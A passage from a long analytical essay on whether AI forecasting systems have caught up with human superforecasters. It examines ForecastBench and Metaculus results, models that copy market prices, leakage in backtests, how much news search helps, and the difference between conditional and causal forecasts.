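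The Metaculus matches depend on neither the old baseline nor the statistical adjustment. Good Judgment cited them in July as evidence that Pros still led "by a large margin". That was true through mid-2025, but the lead had almost disappeared by Spring 2026. The near tie applies only to the ten best bots, and a typical AI forecaster is still clearly worse than a Pro. Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots scored 12.08 points below the Pros in Summer 2026.

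### Superforecasters working alone

Good Judgment also objects that the 2024 superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Its clients, by contrast, get forecasts that superforecasters have discussed and revised. In the Good Judgment Project's randomized experiments, teams consistently beat individuals, so FRI may have underestimated how well superforecasters can do.

FRI's use of the median makes up for some of this, but each median pooled only a few forecasts. According to *AIA Forecaster*, an average of eight superforecasters answered each question, and some questions had only three answers.

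The Metaculus matches provide a better reply, because the Pros worked together and the best bots still nearly tied with them in 2026. The Pros had three days per question, much less time than Good Judgment's teams can spend on a client's problem, but the result still counts against the view that teamwork would restore a large human lead.

Nobody has tested the effect of updating in the same way. ForecastBench takes one forecast per market question from both people and AI, so superforecasters lose the advantage of updating that they have in their normal work. It is unclear whether regular updates would help people or AI more. Experienced people may be better at judging which news matters, as Good Judgment argues, but an AI system can repeat its research every hour at little cost.

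### The choice of questions

FRI considers Cassi's lead on market questions significant because those questions call for judgment, but Good Judgment replies that many of them require little. Two of FRI's examples were whether Lionel Messi would score more goals than Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. A forecaster can base much of a forecast for either question on a sports or climate database. Good Judgment collects its topics from decision-makers, who it says more often ask about new geopolitical situations and emerging risks where there is little data. Its chief executive, Warren Hatch, told The New York Times that when data are sparse and conditions are changing, "machines are backward looking by definition".

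Many market questions are also close to settled when forecasters receive them. Dominus found that half of them had a market price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. Almost any informed forecaster will do well on such questions, so they do little to distinguish excellent forecasters from good ones.

Some evidence suggests that the choice of questions changes the result. *AIA Forecaster*, a paper by researchers at the investment firm Bridgewater, reports that their system beat the market on 76 market questions from ForecastBench, scoring 0.075 to the market's 0.097 (lower is better). On a harder test, the system scored 0.126 and the market 0.111. The researchers built that test from 322 prediction markets on politics, economics and technology, leaving out sports and weather and requiring at least 5,000 traded contracts per market. The system forecast each market at five dates, for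 1,610 questions in all.

This supports Good Judgment's claim that ForecastBench is an easy test. It does not show that people would have done better on the harder test, because no superforecasters took it. Good Judgment's published comparisons do not show this either. They mostly cover interest rates and elections, for which market prices, polls and economic data are plentiful, rather than the questions with little data on which Good Judgment believes people are strongest.

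FRI's planned new round would bring the human forecasts up to date, but Good Judgment warns that if it is run like the last one, those forecasts will become outdated too. Good Judgment proposes a new competition in which decision-makers would nominate the questions, people and AI would update their forecasts over various periods, and a public dashboard would show the results.

### How repeating a market price earns a good score

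The most technical objection is that ForecastBench shows forecasters market prices, so a system can get a good Brier score by submitting the price it was given, without adding any new information.

Suppose a prediction market covers 100 yes-or-no questions. On each one, the market price gives one answer an 80% chance, and that answer proves correct 80 times. Clara submits the market's price as her forecast every time. David does his own research without seeing the price, gives one answer a 70% chance on each question, and is right 70 times.

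Clara's Brier score is 0.160 and David's is 0.210, so Clara ranks higher. But someone who can already see the market price learns nothing from her. David is less accurate but more useful to that person, because his mistakes differ from the market's. Suppose he and the market favor the same answer on 62 questions, and that answer is correct on 56 of them, or 90%. On the other 38 questions, where they disagree, the market is right on 24, or 63%. Someone who knew this track record could replace the market's constant 80% with 90% when David agrees with it and 63% when he doesn't.

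| Forecaster | Brier score alone | Brier score when combined with the price |
|---|---|---|
| Clara, who repeats the price | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| David, who works without it | 0.210 | 0.143 |

GPT-4.5 behaved much like Clara. Good Judgment, citing FRI's October 2025 results, reports that the model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt. A correlation of 1 would mean the forecasts and prices rose and fell in exact proportion. Good Judgment complained that FRI had not addressed, in its July 2026 announcement, whether the newer systems were also following the market.

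A high correlation with the market price does not prove copying, because the price on a busy market is often close to the best available estimate, and a forecaster who never saw it would often arrive at a similar number. The superforecasters also had the market price for all 90 of their market questions, and they used it. Dominus quotes one who wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." It is more useful to measure how much each group improved on the price.

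### What AI systems add to the price

Dominus calculated the score a forecaster would get by always submitting the price ForecastBench supplied. In August 2026 this score was 70.9 on the Brier Index, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters and 76.6 for Cassi's best system. Three-quarters of the 273 entries on the leaderboard scored 70.9 or lower.

The simple models that FRI runs itself depend heavily on the market price. On market questions, their median score was 51.5 without the price, barely better than answering 50% every time, and 68.1 with it. Even with the price, they would have scored better by repeating it unchanged. The 2024 models had the same weakness. *AIA Forecaster* notes that the best of them overall had a Brier score of 0.109 on market questions, worse than the 0.096 for the price in its prompt.

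In Dominus's most quoted result, 442 of the 527 entries with enough resolved questions were significantly less accurate than the market, and none was reliably more accurate after a correction for the number of tests. Some correction is needed because, even if all 527 entries were exactly as good as the market, about 13 would look significantly better by luck.

However, the 442 figure exaggerates the failure. Dominus says these entries did worse than the price they were shown, but the calculation uses the market's price ten days later, when forecasts were due. That later price was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.0767 compared with 0.0843 for the earlier one, so a system that copied the price in its prompt could count as significantly worse than the market. Comparing entries with a copier's score of 70.9 is fairer, and still puts most of them at or below the level of copying.

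Without the correction for multiple tests, two forecasters beat the market by a statistically significant margin, Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters' median (p = 0.017). Dominus argues that these two don't need the correction because other people had singled them out before the analysis. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the human benchmark from the start, but less convincing for Cassi's system. FRI singled it out because it had already ranked first on much of the same data.

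Even so, copying cannot explain Cassi's result. Submitting the more accurate price from the due date would have scored only 72.3, more than four points below Cassi. The possibility of copying is a strong reason to distrust a respectable score in the middle of the leaderboard, but it is only a weak objection to the claim that the best system has caught up with the superforecasters, who had the same prices and improved on them by about as much as Cassi did.

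*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (preprint, June 2026) measures added information more directly. Its author, Vaticinus Research, develops forecasting systems. The paper compares predictions based on the market price alone with predictions based on both the price and a model's forecast, and calculates how much adding the forecast improves the log score. By this measure, David would add some information despite his worse Brier score, while Clara would add none.

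Across 25 rounds of ForecastBench and about 371,000 forecasts, leading language models added about 0.001 nats (the unit of the natural-log score) per question, or a tenth of a point on Metaculus's scale. Superforecasters added about 0.09 nats, or nine points. The models of 2026 added no more than those of 2023.

This result would be very damaging to the parity claim if it held for all AI forecasters, but it is a weak guide to systems like Cassi's. The AI figure mostly describes models that FRI ran with simple prompts, and nobody claims that those have reached parity. Outside entries that did their own research added somewhat more, though Vaticinus calls this signal fragile. The human figure comes from a single round, with 23 superforecasters and 56 market questions, and Vaticinus does not treat it as a general estimate. The preprint is best read as evidence that newer models did not by themselves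 improve on market prices.

Bridgewater's system shows that a full harness can find information that traders have missed or undervalued. On the 1,610 harder questions, the system was less accurate than the market, but a weighted average of the two, with about a third of the weight on the system, scored 0.106, better than the market's 0.111 (lower is better).

### Interest rates and Senate races

Good Judgment's preferred outside evidence is a Financial Times test that compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. The backtest began with the November 2024 meeting and included controls to keep out later information. According to Good Judgment, the AI only matched the market, and the newspaper concluded that the system lacked the judgment to see where the market was wrong. Harford also writes that AI systems do no better or worse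 than the market on rate decisions.

The system's explanations suggest that it matched the market so closely because it drew on market-based forecasts. For the April 2026 meeting, it wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". A week before the September 2025 meeting, it cited the CME FedWatch Tool, which derives probabilities from futures prices, and the prediction market Polymarket.

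Good Judgment's *Alternative data* cites a separate Financial Times article that found superforecasters 30% more accurate on average than futures prices in 2024 and 2025. If AI only matches the market and superforecasters beat it, superforecasters should also beat AI on these questions. This is the best evidence in Good Judgment's case because it concerns decisions clients care about and an AI system with access to current information.

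But the sample is small. The Fed's rate-setting committee normally meets eight times a year, so a test that ran from November 2024 to July 2026 covered at most about 14 decisions, and traders predict many of those with near certainty. Good Judgment highlights September 2025, when superforecasters gave a rate cut a 100% chance, the market was in the low 90s, and the AI was below 90% before it caught up. The Fed did cut rates, so a forecast of 100% would have a Brier score of 0 and one of 88% would have a score of 0.014. One meeting is weak evidence of who has better judgment, especially since a forecast of 100% allows no chance of being wrong.

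Good Judgment also cites the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023, when futures prices swung sharply toward an end to the Fed's rate rises. Superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts and turned out to be right. Good Judgment argues that an AI that relies on market trackers can't avoid this kind of overreaction, because its forecasts move whenever the market does. That would be true of the system the newspaper tested. But its designers could have withheld market prices, as Bridgewater's researchers did in a live test, so the weakness does not apply to AI forecasting in general.

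The newest comparison comes from the US midterm elections. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) scores superforecasters' and Polymarket's forecasts for 16 races as of November 2, the day before the vote. It was published the day after the vote, before Alaska had a winner, so it gives two results. Superforecasters were more accurate in both, scoring 0.086 against Polymarket's 0.101 if the Democrat Mary Peltola won Alaska, and 0.108 against 0.130 if the Republican Dan Sullivan won.

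This is a contest between people and a market, with no AI system taking part. It also contains less evidence than 16 races might suggest. Assuming a Peltola win, five races account for the superforecasters' whole lead, and the Democrat won all five:

| Race | Superforecasters' chance of the winner | Polymarket's chance of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 52% | 43% |
| Kansas | 55% | 53% |
| Michigan | 84% | 75% |
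| Ohio | 85% | 74% |
| South Carolina | 30% | 26% |

Senate races tend to move together because a national swing affects all of them. Judging the national mood to be slightly more favorable to Democrats would have been enough to do better in all five states. The superforecasters may well have had good reasons for their view, but the result is closer to one correct call about the election than to five separate successes.

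### Backtests and leaked answers

Some claims of parity rest on backtests, which are quick and cheap to run but vulnerable to temporal leakage. Leakage occurs when information from after the supposed forecast date reaches the model, so a system can appear to have predicted an outcome that it found in a news article.

*AIA Forecaster* is the most careful of these studies, and it states in its abstract that Bridgewater's system "verifiably achieves expert-level forecasting at scale". On the 498 questions superforecasters answered in July 2024, the system had a Brier score of 0.1076, and the superforecasters' median scored 0.1110. On a later snapshot of the benchmark with 602 questions, the scores were 0.1099 and 0.1152. The paper describes the system as statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The system's small lead did not extend to market questions, where it scored 0.0753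 and the superforecasters scored 0.0740.

The researchers used a model whose training data ended before July 2024, so the main risk was that its web search would reveal the answers. In their example, the model is asked whether Alphabet's stock would reach $190 by December 2024, and even a general search for "Google stock price analysis" can return an article reporting that it did. Limiting the search to older articles does not reliably prevent this, because websites update their pages and search engines often get the dates wrong.

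The researchers had a language model check search results for leaks of later information, then checked 502 of its decisions by hand. The model had caught 16 leaks and missed nine. They estimated that 1.65% of all search results contained a leak. Even this low rate can affect many questions, because the system runs ten agents that each search repeatedly. If a question drew on 50 results and leaks occurred at random, more than half of all questions would involve at least one leak.

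The paper reports two checks on how much leakage mattered, using a version of the system without its last two processing steps. Removing every flagged result changed the Brier score from 0.1159 to 0.1161. Replacing the forecast with 50% on any question with five or more flags changed it to 0.1166. Both changes are much smaller than the system's lead of 0.0034 over the superforecasters, which suggests that leakage did not create the tie. But neither check can account for leaks that the language model missed, and a few of those could produce a lead this small.

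A backtest can also overstate a system's accuracy without any leak. Bridgewater's researchers compared search tools, ways of combining forecasts and statistical corrections on the same July 2024 questions they used to compare the system with superforecasters. A design that scores best on one set of questions will usually do a little worse on the next. For the final correction, the researchers guarded against this by taking its strength from earlier research instead of fitting it to the data. That correction put the system ahead. Without it, the system scored 0.1125, slightly worse than the superforecasters' 0.1110. The system stayed ahead when the researchers applied the same kind of correction to the superforecasters' forecasts.

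Live questions remove the risk of leakage. In August 2025 the researchers ran their system on open prediction markets without letting it see the prices. On the 64 markets that closed by August 26, it scored 0.1002 and the market scored 0.1111. The researchers acknowledge that 64 markets are too few to establish a difference. All of these markets closed within 11 days of the start of the test, and the system was compared with market prices, so even a clear win would not have settled how it compares with superforecasters. The 2026 near ties on ForecastBench and Metaculus are stronger evidence of parity than any backtest, since every AI forecast in them came before the event.

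## The explanation from missing and stale information

AI systems may have trailed the best human forecasters because they lacked current information. Someone forecasting an election can read this morning's polls, while a language model that relies on its training data may have only last year's. On this view, the models reason well enough, and better search would close the gap. Early evidence came in 2024, when adding news search improved Halawi and colleagues' system nearly three times as much as extra training did.

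A model can lack information for three reasons, and each needs a different remedy. First, it knows little about events after its knowledge cutoff, which a search can fix. Second, a system that does search may still miss public news because its queries were poor or the decisive report came out after it looked. Better and more frequent searches help with that. Third, journalists rarely write about some places and topics, so the training data and search results are both thin, and better searches cannot supply the missing information.

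### How much search helps

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) tested eight models on the same 287 questions with and without search. Every question had a forecast date of July 1, 2026, and the models were supposed to see only material from before that date. Search raised all eight models' scores, by an average of 3.4 points on the Brier Index, where always answering 50% scores 50. The best model with search, GPT-6 Astra, rose from 54.3 to 58.4.

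One question was whether South Korea's central bank would hold its main interest rate at 2.50% in mid-July. Without search, the models extrapolated from a long series of holds and gave another hold a 60% to 83% chance. With search, they found that the bank's committee had split at its last vote, that inflation was accelerating, and that the governor had given new guidance. Every model cut its forecast to 30% or less, and the bank raised the rate.

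Leaked answers explain little of this gain. About four-fifths of it remained when the models could search only an archive of pages saved before July 1.

Search also brought the leading models level with the market. On the 54 questions that matched a Polymarket contract, all eight models trailed the market price by 1.8 to 10.8 points without search. With search, six of them scored between 1.8 points below the market and 2.7 points above it. However, the market was not a very strong benchmark, since half of the 33 questions taken directly from Polymarket had attracted only about $10,000 or less in trades.

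*WorldReasoner* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) found a similarly important gain with different models. Search over dated articles raised the share of correct answers from 58.7% to 68.8% at a simulated date halfway through the period each question was open. Later news added about as much again. A version of the system that also drew diagrams of causes and effects got 64.4% right at the halfway point and 74.7% when it could read articles up to the day before the question was resolved.

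Current information matters, but a lot of error remained even when GPT-6 Astra could search. Its squared error was 69% of what it would have been if it had answered 50% to every question.

### Events before and after the knowledge cutoff

If old training data were a serious handicap, a model without search should do much better on events its training data cover. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested this on 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions. Half resolved by the end of 2024, and half on or after June 30, 2025. Four Claude models and two older Qwen models received only the text of each question.

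The Claude models did slightly better on the later questions, which covered events that were meant to be new to them. Their Brier scores were 0.183 to 0.192 on those questions and 0.196 to 0.220 on the earlier ones.

This was partly because the later questions were easier. Their outcomes were less evenly split between Yes and No, which lowered the uncertainty term of the Brier score from 0.233 to 0.215. The study gives the other two terms for Claude Opus. Its discrimination fell from 0.048 to 0.034, as expected if the model remembered some of the earlier outcomes. Its calibration error also fell, from 0.023 to 0.012, which made up for most of the lost discrimination.

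The study also used the same dividing date for all the models, which was too early for Claude Sonnet 4.6. That model's training data run to January 2026, so about 480 of its 1,152 "later" questions had resolved before its cutoff.

More fundamentally, a model doesn't retain everything that happened before its cutoff. Many of these markets were about sports results, cryptocurrency prices or the weather, and few people write about a routine market after it closes. The Claude models seem to have retained the outcomes of prominent events and little else, which would explain how their scores varied with trading volume. On the earlier questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.026 better on the most heavily traded third of markets than on the least traded third, but on the later questions it scored 0.019 worse on the most traded third. The other Claude models showed the same reversal.

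The cutoff mattered much more in a study of questions from Metaculus tournaments, which are probably more newsworthy on average. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on about 200 questions that had resolved before any of their cutoffs and about 275 that resolved after all of them. The models' average Brier score was 0.11 on the first set and 0.24 on the second, barely better than answering 50% every time. Human forecasts from the first two weeks of each question scored 0.232 on the first set and 0.243 on the second, so the later questions were not much harder.

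A comparison of two models confirms that the cutoff caused the difference. On questions from the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose training data ended in September 2024, scored 0.204. On questions that were new to both, GPT-5.1 did slightly better.

These results show the benefit of having read the answer, which is different from the benefit of having recent background knowledge. Human forecasters never have the answer, so the studies of search are better evidence about the gap with superforecasters. They measure the effect of information that a person could also have had.

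### Why telling a model to forget doesn't work

Researchers would like to test new models on old questions, because the newest models have the latest training cutoffs and so the fewest unseen events. One shortcut is to tell the model to pretend it knows only what people knew before, say, January 1, 2023, and then ask about something that happened later that year. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* tested this instruction and found that it removed only 48% of the models' advantage on questions they had seen in training.

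Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a 100% probability that a new country would join NATO in 2023, reasoning that the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments had already ratified the new member's accession. They had not done so by the date it was supposed to be forecasting from. The same model had no memory of the outcome when it was asked whether a country would sign the Artemis Accords, a set of principles for space exploration, in June 2025. It calculated a 63% chance of at least one signature from the recent rate of about one a month, then answered 67%. No country signed that month.

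Most slips are harder to spot than Gemini's. When the models reasoned step by step under the instruction, more than 98% of their written reasoning contained no reference to later events, yet their forecasts were still too good. The instruction changes what a model writes, but it doesn't undo the training that already leads the model to rate some outcomes as more likely than others. A model can then give plausible arguments about base rates for an answer it has partly memorized.

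The instruction closed 91% of the difference on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics. Elections and wars get far more coverage than company figures, so a model has more to forget. Models trained to reason were worse at forgetting than the others, although their written reasoning looked slightly cleaner. A good result from this kind of backtest is therefore not evidence of forecasting skill, especially on geopolitical questions.

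### Replaying old markets with a frozen archive

A sounder backtest uses only events after the model's cutoff and controls what the model can read about them. Filtering an ordinary web search by date isn't enough. In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) ran the same searches before and after the outcomes were known. Despite date filters, the later searches returned pages that nearly revealed the answer for up to 92% of the questions.

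*HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by having the model search a fixed archive of about 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments from January 2024 to January 2026, saved when people posted them. For each resolved Polymarket question, the researchers choose a moment before the market closed, and the search program rejects everything posted after that moment. The model can search posts, open the comments under them and plan further searches before giving a probability. *FutureSim* (2026) applies the same idea to news. It releases articles day by day from an archive of 7.4 million, and the model can't search the web.

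Ye and colleagues tested nine small open models on 216 markets, with and without the archive. All nine models predated the events, so they could not have learned the outcomes in training, which a frozen archive does not prevent. Searching the archive improved the Brier scores of eight models. The largest Qwen model improved most, from 0.234 to 0.179. Search typically raised accuracy by about 14 percentage points when the model found strong evidence and hardly changed it when the model found none.

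The choice of markets inflates these gains. Wang and colleagues point out that the researchers kept only markets for which Reddit posts strongly supported the side that later won. This removes many questions on which the discussion favored the losing side, and a real forecaster would still face those questions. Hindcast works well for comparing two models on identical evidence, but it gives a poor estimate of how much search helps with an ordinary question.

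### When news helps and when it hurts

Even with this favorable selection, search made the models worse on some topics. The biggest losses in Hindcast were in entertainment, where most questions asked whether a certain song would be number one on the Billboard chart that week. Nearly all resolved No. Without search, the models' forecasts stayed close to that base rate, but search turned up fans predicting a hit, and the models treated their enthusiasm as evidence. Search helped in sports, awards and commodity trading, where Reddit users had posted concrete facts before the outcome.

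*Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026) found a similar split with news articles. The study used 150 questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, 25 on each of six topics, from January to July 2025. Four models, including GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, answered each question twice, once from memory and once with up to ten news snippets published before the question opened. The table shows the share of correct answers, averaged over the four models.

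| Topic | From memory | With news |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 47% | 59% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% |
| All topics | 64% | 62% |

Overall, the news did not help. With 25 questions per topic, the smaller differences could easily be due to chance. Some of the study's Brier scores can't be right. GPT-4.1 answered 88% of the geopolitics questions correctly, so its Brier score there should be at most 0.34, but the study reports 0.40.

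Karkar and Chopra blame three kinds of mistake. In recency bias, a model gives too much weight to the latest headlines. In rumor overweighting, it treats speculation as a decision. In definition drift, the news changes how the model interprets the question. Asked whether applications for "MATS" would open in March, one model correctly took this to be an academic program and gave a 58% chance. After reading news about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials, it lowered its forecast to 35%, although the applications did open in March.

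Their example of recency bias is less clear-cut. On June 11, 2025, a model had to forecast whether the S&P 500 stock index would be above 6,050 two days later. Working from memory, it had no current figure for the index, so it considered several possible levels and forecast 34%. When given news that the index was close to 6,000 and that analysts were optimistic, it raised its forecast to 54%. The index did not reach 6,050, so the model's Brier score on the question worsened from 0.116 to 0.292.

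But the news had supplied the fact the model was missing, and the forecast got worse because the model then overestimated the chance of a rise. From 6,000, the index needed to rise by about 0.8% in two days, and the model estimated the probability of this at roughly 50%. If daily changes have a standard deviation of 1%, the probability is only about 28%.

The paper describes its example of rumor overweighting inconsistently. The question was whether US tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June 2025. According to the main text, the model switched from a correct No to a wrong Yes. In the appendix transcript, however, it answers No both times, and its probability of Yes rises from 12% to 42%. Some increase was reasonable, because the articles it was given included reports that tariffs might already be as high as 145%.

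Reading the news does less harm to the forecasts of newer systems that do their own research. In tests by Wang and colleagues, search improved the models' scores by an average of 5.4 points on culture questions and 6.3 on technology questions, two areas where news had made the older models worse. If a question counts as a failure when the models' average Brier score is above 0.25, search fixed 41 failures and caused 11 new ones. Another 76 questions were failures with or without search.

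On one of the spoiled questions, several models predicted that India's space agency would launch an uncrewed test flight by September 15. They mistakenly relied on a launch window from social media, even though they also had a more recent statement from the head of the program that the launch would come at the end of the year or later.

On geopolitics questions, scores fell by an average of 0.7 points with search. There were only 15 such questions, but Karkar and Chopra's models also did no better on geopolitics when given news. Wang and colleagues suggest that coverage of an unresolved crisis is mostly commentary and competing predictions. If so, reading more articles gives a forecaster more opinions but few new facts.

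### Conflicts that the press barely covers

The English-language press covers some wars far more than others. Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, divided the number of news articles about each of 22 countries by the number of violent events and protests there from 2020 to early 2026. Myanmar had 0.29 articles per event and Israel 63.9. Language models learn largely from English text, so their training data probably contains much less about Myanmar's war than its scale warrants.

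Nemkova then asked two models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, whether deaths from armed conflict in a country would rise more than 30% above their recent level over the next 30 days. The models received only the country's name and the dates. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and Meta released Llama 3.3 that December, so both were old by the time of the study.

The models' answers hardly varied. For the seven least covered countries, Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases and was right in 53. For the four most covered countries, GPT-4o predicted no escalation in all 120 cases and was right in 115. GPT-4o's answers are defensible, because a well-calibrated forecaster might have put the risk at 4% every month and so also answered No every time. The same reasoning doesn't justify Llama's constant Yes, since escalation occurred in only about a quarter of its cases.

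A simple statistical formula predicted escalations better than both Llama and GPT-4o. Nemkova scored all three with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that rewards catching escalations and penalizes false alarms. The formula scored 0.402, Llama 0.374 and GPT-4o 0.333, the same score as answering Yes to every question. But the formula used recent figures on deaths and violent events, including whether deaths were rising, and the models had none of this. The comparison mainly shows that current data predict escalation better than a country's reputation does.

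To see whether data would help the models, Nemkova gave them three months of event counts. Llama's score fell to 0.252 and GPT-4o's to 0.168. The result shows that these two models handled a short series of numbers badly. Nemkova concludes that the models' main problem is interpreting evidence rather than lacking it, but this goes too far because the models still had worse data than the formula. Their figures were for events, although the question was about deaths, and came from an earlier period.

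It is also unclear whether thin coverage caused the constant answers, since they appeared both where coverage was thinnest and where it was heaviest. A current system with search might do much better. The one de Neufville describes could read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, so these systems can sometimes find local information. Nobody seems to have repeated Nemkova's test with such a system.

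### Giving both sides the same dossier

If missing or stale information explained the whole gap, a model given the same dossier as a superforecaster should forecast equally well. If the model still did worse, the rest of the gap would have to come from how it used the evidence or from the superforecaster's background knowledge. No published study appears to have run this test with superforecasters.

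ForecastGym comes closest. Every two days for two weeks in September 2026, Tao and colleagues ran searches on 150 open prediction-market questions through four search services and saved the results. Once the outcomes were known, they removed any mention of the market price from the saved results and gave them to four models. Every model was less accurate than the market.

That alone doesn't show poor judgment, because traders could know things that the searches had missed. Tao and colleagues therefore examined the cases where a model was furthest behind the market. Public information missing from the dossier explained nearly three times as much of the shortfall as the model's misreading of the information it had. This is the best direct support for the information explanation, although misreading also contributed. The analysis covers only the worst cases in one batch of questions, and it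 compares models with a market, not with superforecasters.

Other evidence suggests that models have trouble using the information they have. In *RAP* (2026), a test about trends in scientific research, models found papers that contained a useful signal, but their final judgments did not fully reflect it. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025), models that received relevant-looking facts forecast no better than models that received none, though the facts may not have been useful for those questions.

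ForecastBench provides a further test of this explanation, because its simple models had market prices, which reflect much of what traders know. The models' own views made their forecasts less accurate than those prices, while the superforecasters' forecasts were more accurate.

The near ties of 2026 don't show how much of the old gap was due to information, because search tools and the models themselves improved over the same period. A direct test would have superforecasters and an AI system each forecast from the information the other had found. The main difference between them would be research if accuracy depended mostly on which information was used, and judgment if it depended mostly on who made the forecast.

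## The explanation from weak causal reasoning

Two forecasters who have read the same articles can still disagree because they may have different beliefs about what causes what. The second main explanation of the gap is that AI systems are weak at causal reasoning. On this account, language models can identify what usually happens and extend a trend, but they often fail to infer how one event changes the chances of another.

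One such failure involved a bill in Brazil's Congress to promote recycling and reuse. The lower house had repeatedly scheduled a vote on it in 2025 but had never held one. In a backtest from mid-October, an AI forecaster running Claude Opus 4.6 gave the bill a 30% chance of passing by the end of the year. The house passed it on October 29, twelve days before Brazil hosted COP30, the UN climate summit. Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, found that the system had run 17 searches about the bill's number and procedural status but none about the summit or the climate, and did not consider why the government might want the bill passed just then.

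Missing information doesn't seem to be the only problem here. When the researchers ran the system again, it found the summit in its search results and still gave a probability of only 35%, because it put more weight on the bill's history of delays. The first run also shows that the two explanations are hard to separate, because a forecaster who doesn't think of a possible cause won't search for news about it.

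### Conditional and causal forecasts

A conditional forecast, written P(Y|X), is the probability of an outcome Y given that another event X happens. A causal forecast, written P(Y|do(X)), is the probability of Y if someone brought X about and everything before X stayed the same. The two can differ widely even when both are correct.

Suppose a country is about to hold an election, and there is a 40% chance that its economy is in bad shape now. The opposition has an 80% chance of winning if the economy is bad and a 40% chance if it is good. A bad economy also tends to last: the chance of a bad economy next year is 60% if it is bad now and 20% if it is good. Who wins makes no difference to the economy. In 1,000 possible versions of this country, the average result would be:

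| Economy now | Election | Versions | Of these, bad economy next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Opposition wins | 320 | 192 |
| Bad | Opposition loses | 80 | 48 |
| Good | Opposition wins | 240 | 48 |
| Good | Opposition loses | 360 | 72 |

The opposition wins in 560 versions, and the economy is bad the next year in 240 of them, or 43%. The opposition loses in 440, and the economy is bad the next year in 120 of those, or 27%. The difference of 16 percentage points between these conditional forecasts does not show that electing the opposition raises the risk of a bad economy by that much.

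The causal forecast is the share of the 1,000 versions that would have a bad economy next year if the opposition were put into office in all of them. The economy is bad now in 400 versions, and 240 of those would have a bad economy next year. It is good now in the other 600, and 120 of those would have a bad economy next year. The total is 360, or 36%. The forecast is also 36% if the government is kept in office in all 1,000. The 16-point difference comes entirely from the present economy, which affects both the election and next year's economy.

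The same calculation in symbols, with z standing for the state of the economy now, is

P(Y|X) = Σ P(Y|X, z) · P(z|X)

P(Y|do(X)) = Σ P(Y|X, z) · P(z).

The conditional and causal forecasts differ only in their weights. The conditional forecast gives the case of a bad economy now a weight of 57%, because that is its share of the versions where the opposition wins, while the causal forecast gives it the original 40%.

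An investor who will trade after the election result comes in needs the conditional forecast, since an opposition win is a sign that the economy was already in trouble, but a voter choosing between the parties needs the causal forecast.

Researchers at FRI pointed out to Alexander that AI could use the formula to make causal forecasts. It could forecast the outcome for every combination of relevant background conditions, then average the results. Ten yes-or-no conditions have 1,024 combinations, which is too many for people but manageable for a language model. At least one company does something similar, though Alexander knows of no study of how well it works. The method fails if the list of conditions leaves out an important common cause or includes a consequence of X. For example, holding the next government's budget fixed would hide any effect the election has through the budget.

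### A correct answer to the wrong question

Today's models can sometimes reason about common causes very well. In an example from *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts and also produced the study of the Brazilian bill, asked Claude Opus 5 about a possible US law pausing the training of the most advanced AI before the end of 2026. The model estimated a 62% chance of an AI-caused event with more than $1 billion in damage if the law passed, and an 8% chance if it did not.

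A policymaker who saw only the two percentages could read them as a causal forecast and wrongly conclude that a pause would make a disaster about eight times more likely. The model gave the law only a 1.5% chance of passing, and its rationale was instead that Congress would act so fast only after a severe shock, which would probably involve serious damage as well. This is sound conditional reasoning, which a system that merely extended past patterns would be unlikely to produce.

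To get causal answers, FutureSearch tells its forecaster to imagine advising the person about to make a decision, and to forecast the outcome of each option separately, including how other people would react. It recommends this method only when one identifiable person is deciding, supplies the relevant background, will decide soon and can't easily reverse the choice. A foundation considering a grant meets all four conditions, but the policymaker wondering about a pause doesn't, because Congress decides as a body. FutureSearch bases its confidence in the method on reading the model's reasoning, and gives no accuracy figures for the causal forecasts.

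### Why ordinary tournaments can't test this

A conditional question can be scored only if its condition comes true. If the chance of a pause is 1.5%, researchers would need to ask roughly 67 questions with conditions that unlikely to score one, on average. Prediction markets have the same problem and must refund bets when the condition fails. Causal forecasts are even harder to score because only one course of events can be observed. After an election, for example, nobody can see how the economy would have done under the party that lost.

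The first version of ForecastBench came close to testing conditional reasoning. According to a presentation by ForecastBench (2025), it included 500 pairs of questions, and AI systems had to give a probability for each combination of answers: both Yes, both No, only the first Yes, and only the second Yes. Those four probabilities imply a conditional forecast. For example, if a model gives a 20% chance that both events happen and a 40% chance that the first happens, its forecasts imply a 50% chance that the second happens if the first does.

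But the human forecasters never saw the pairs. The benchmark calculated their answers from their forecasts on the single questions, assuming that the two events were independent. The human figures therefore included no judgment about how one event affects another, so the comparison could not show whether humans or AI models were better at judging this.

FRI later tested conditional questions directly. In November 2026, Alexander wrote that about a year earlier FRI had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The models seemed not to fully understand what such questions meant. Alexander's is the only public account of the result, as FRI does not appear to have published the test.

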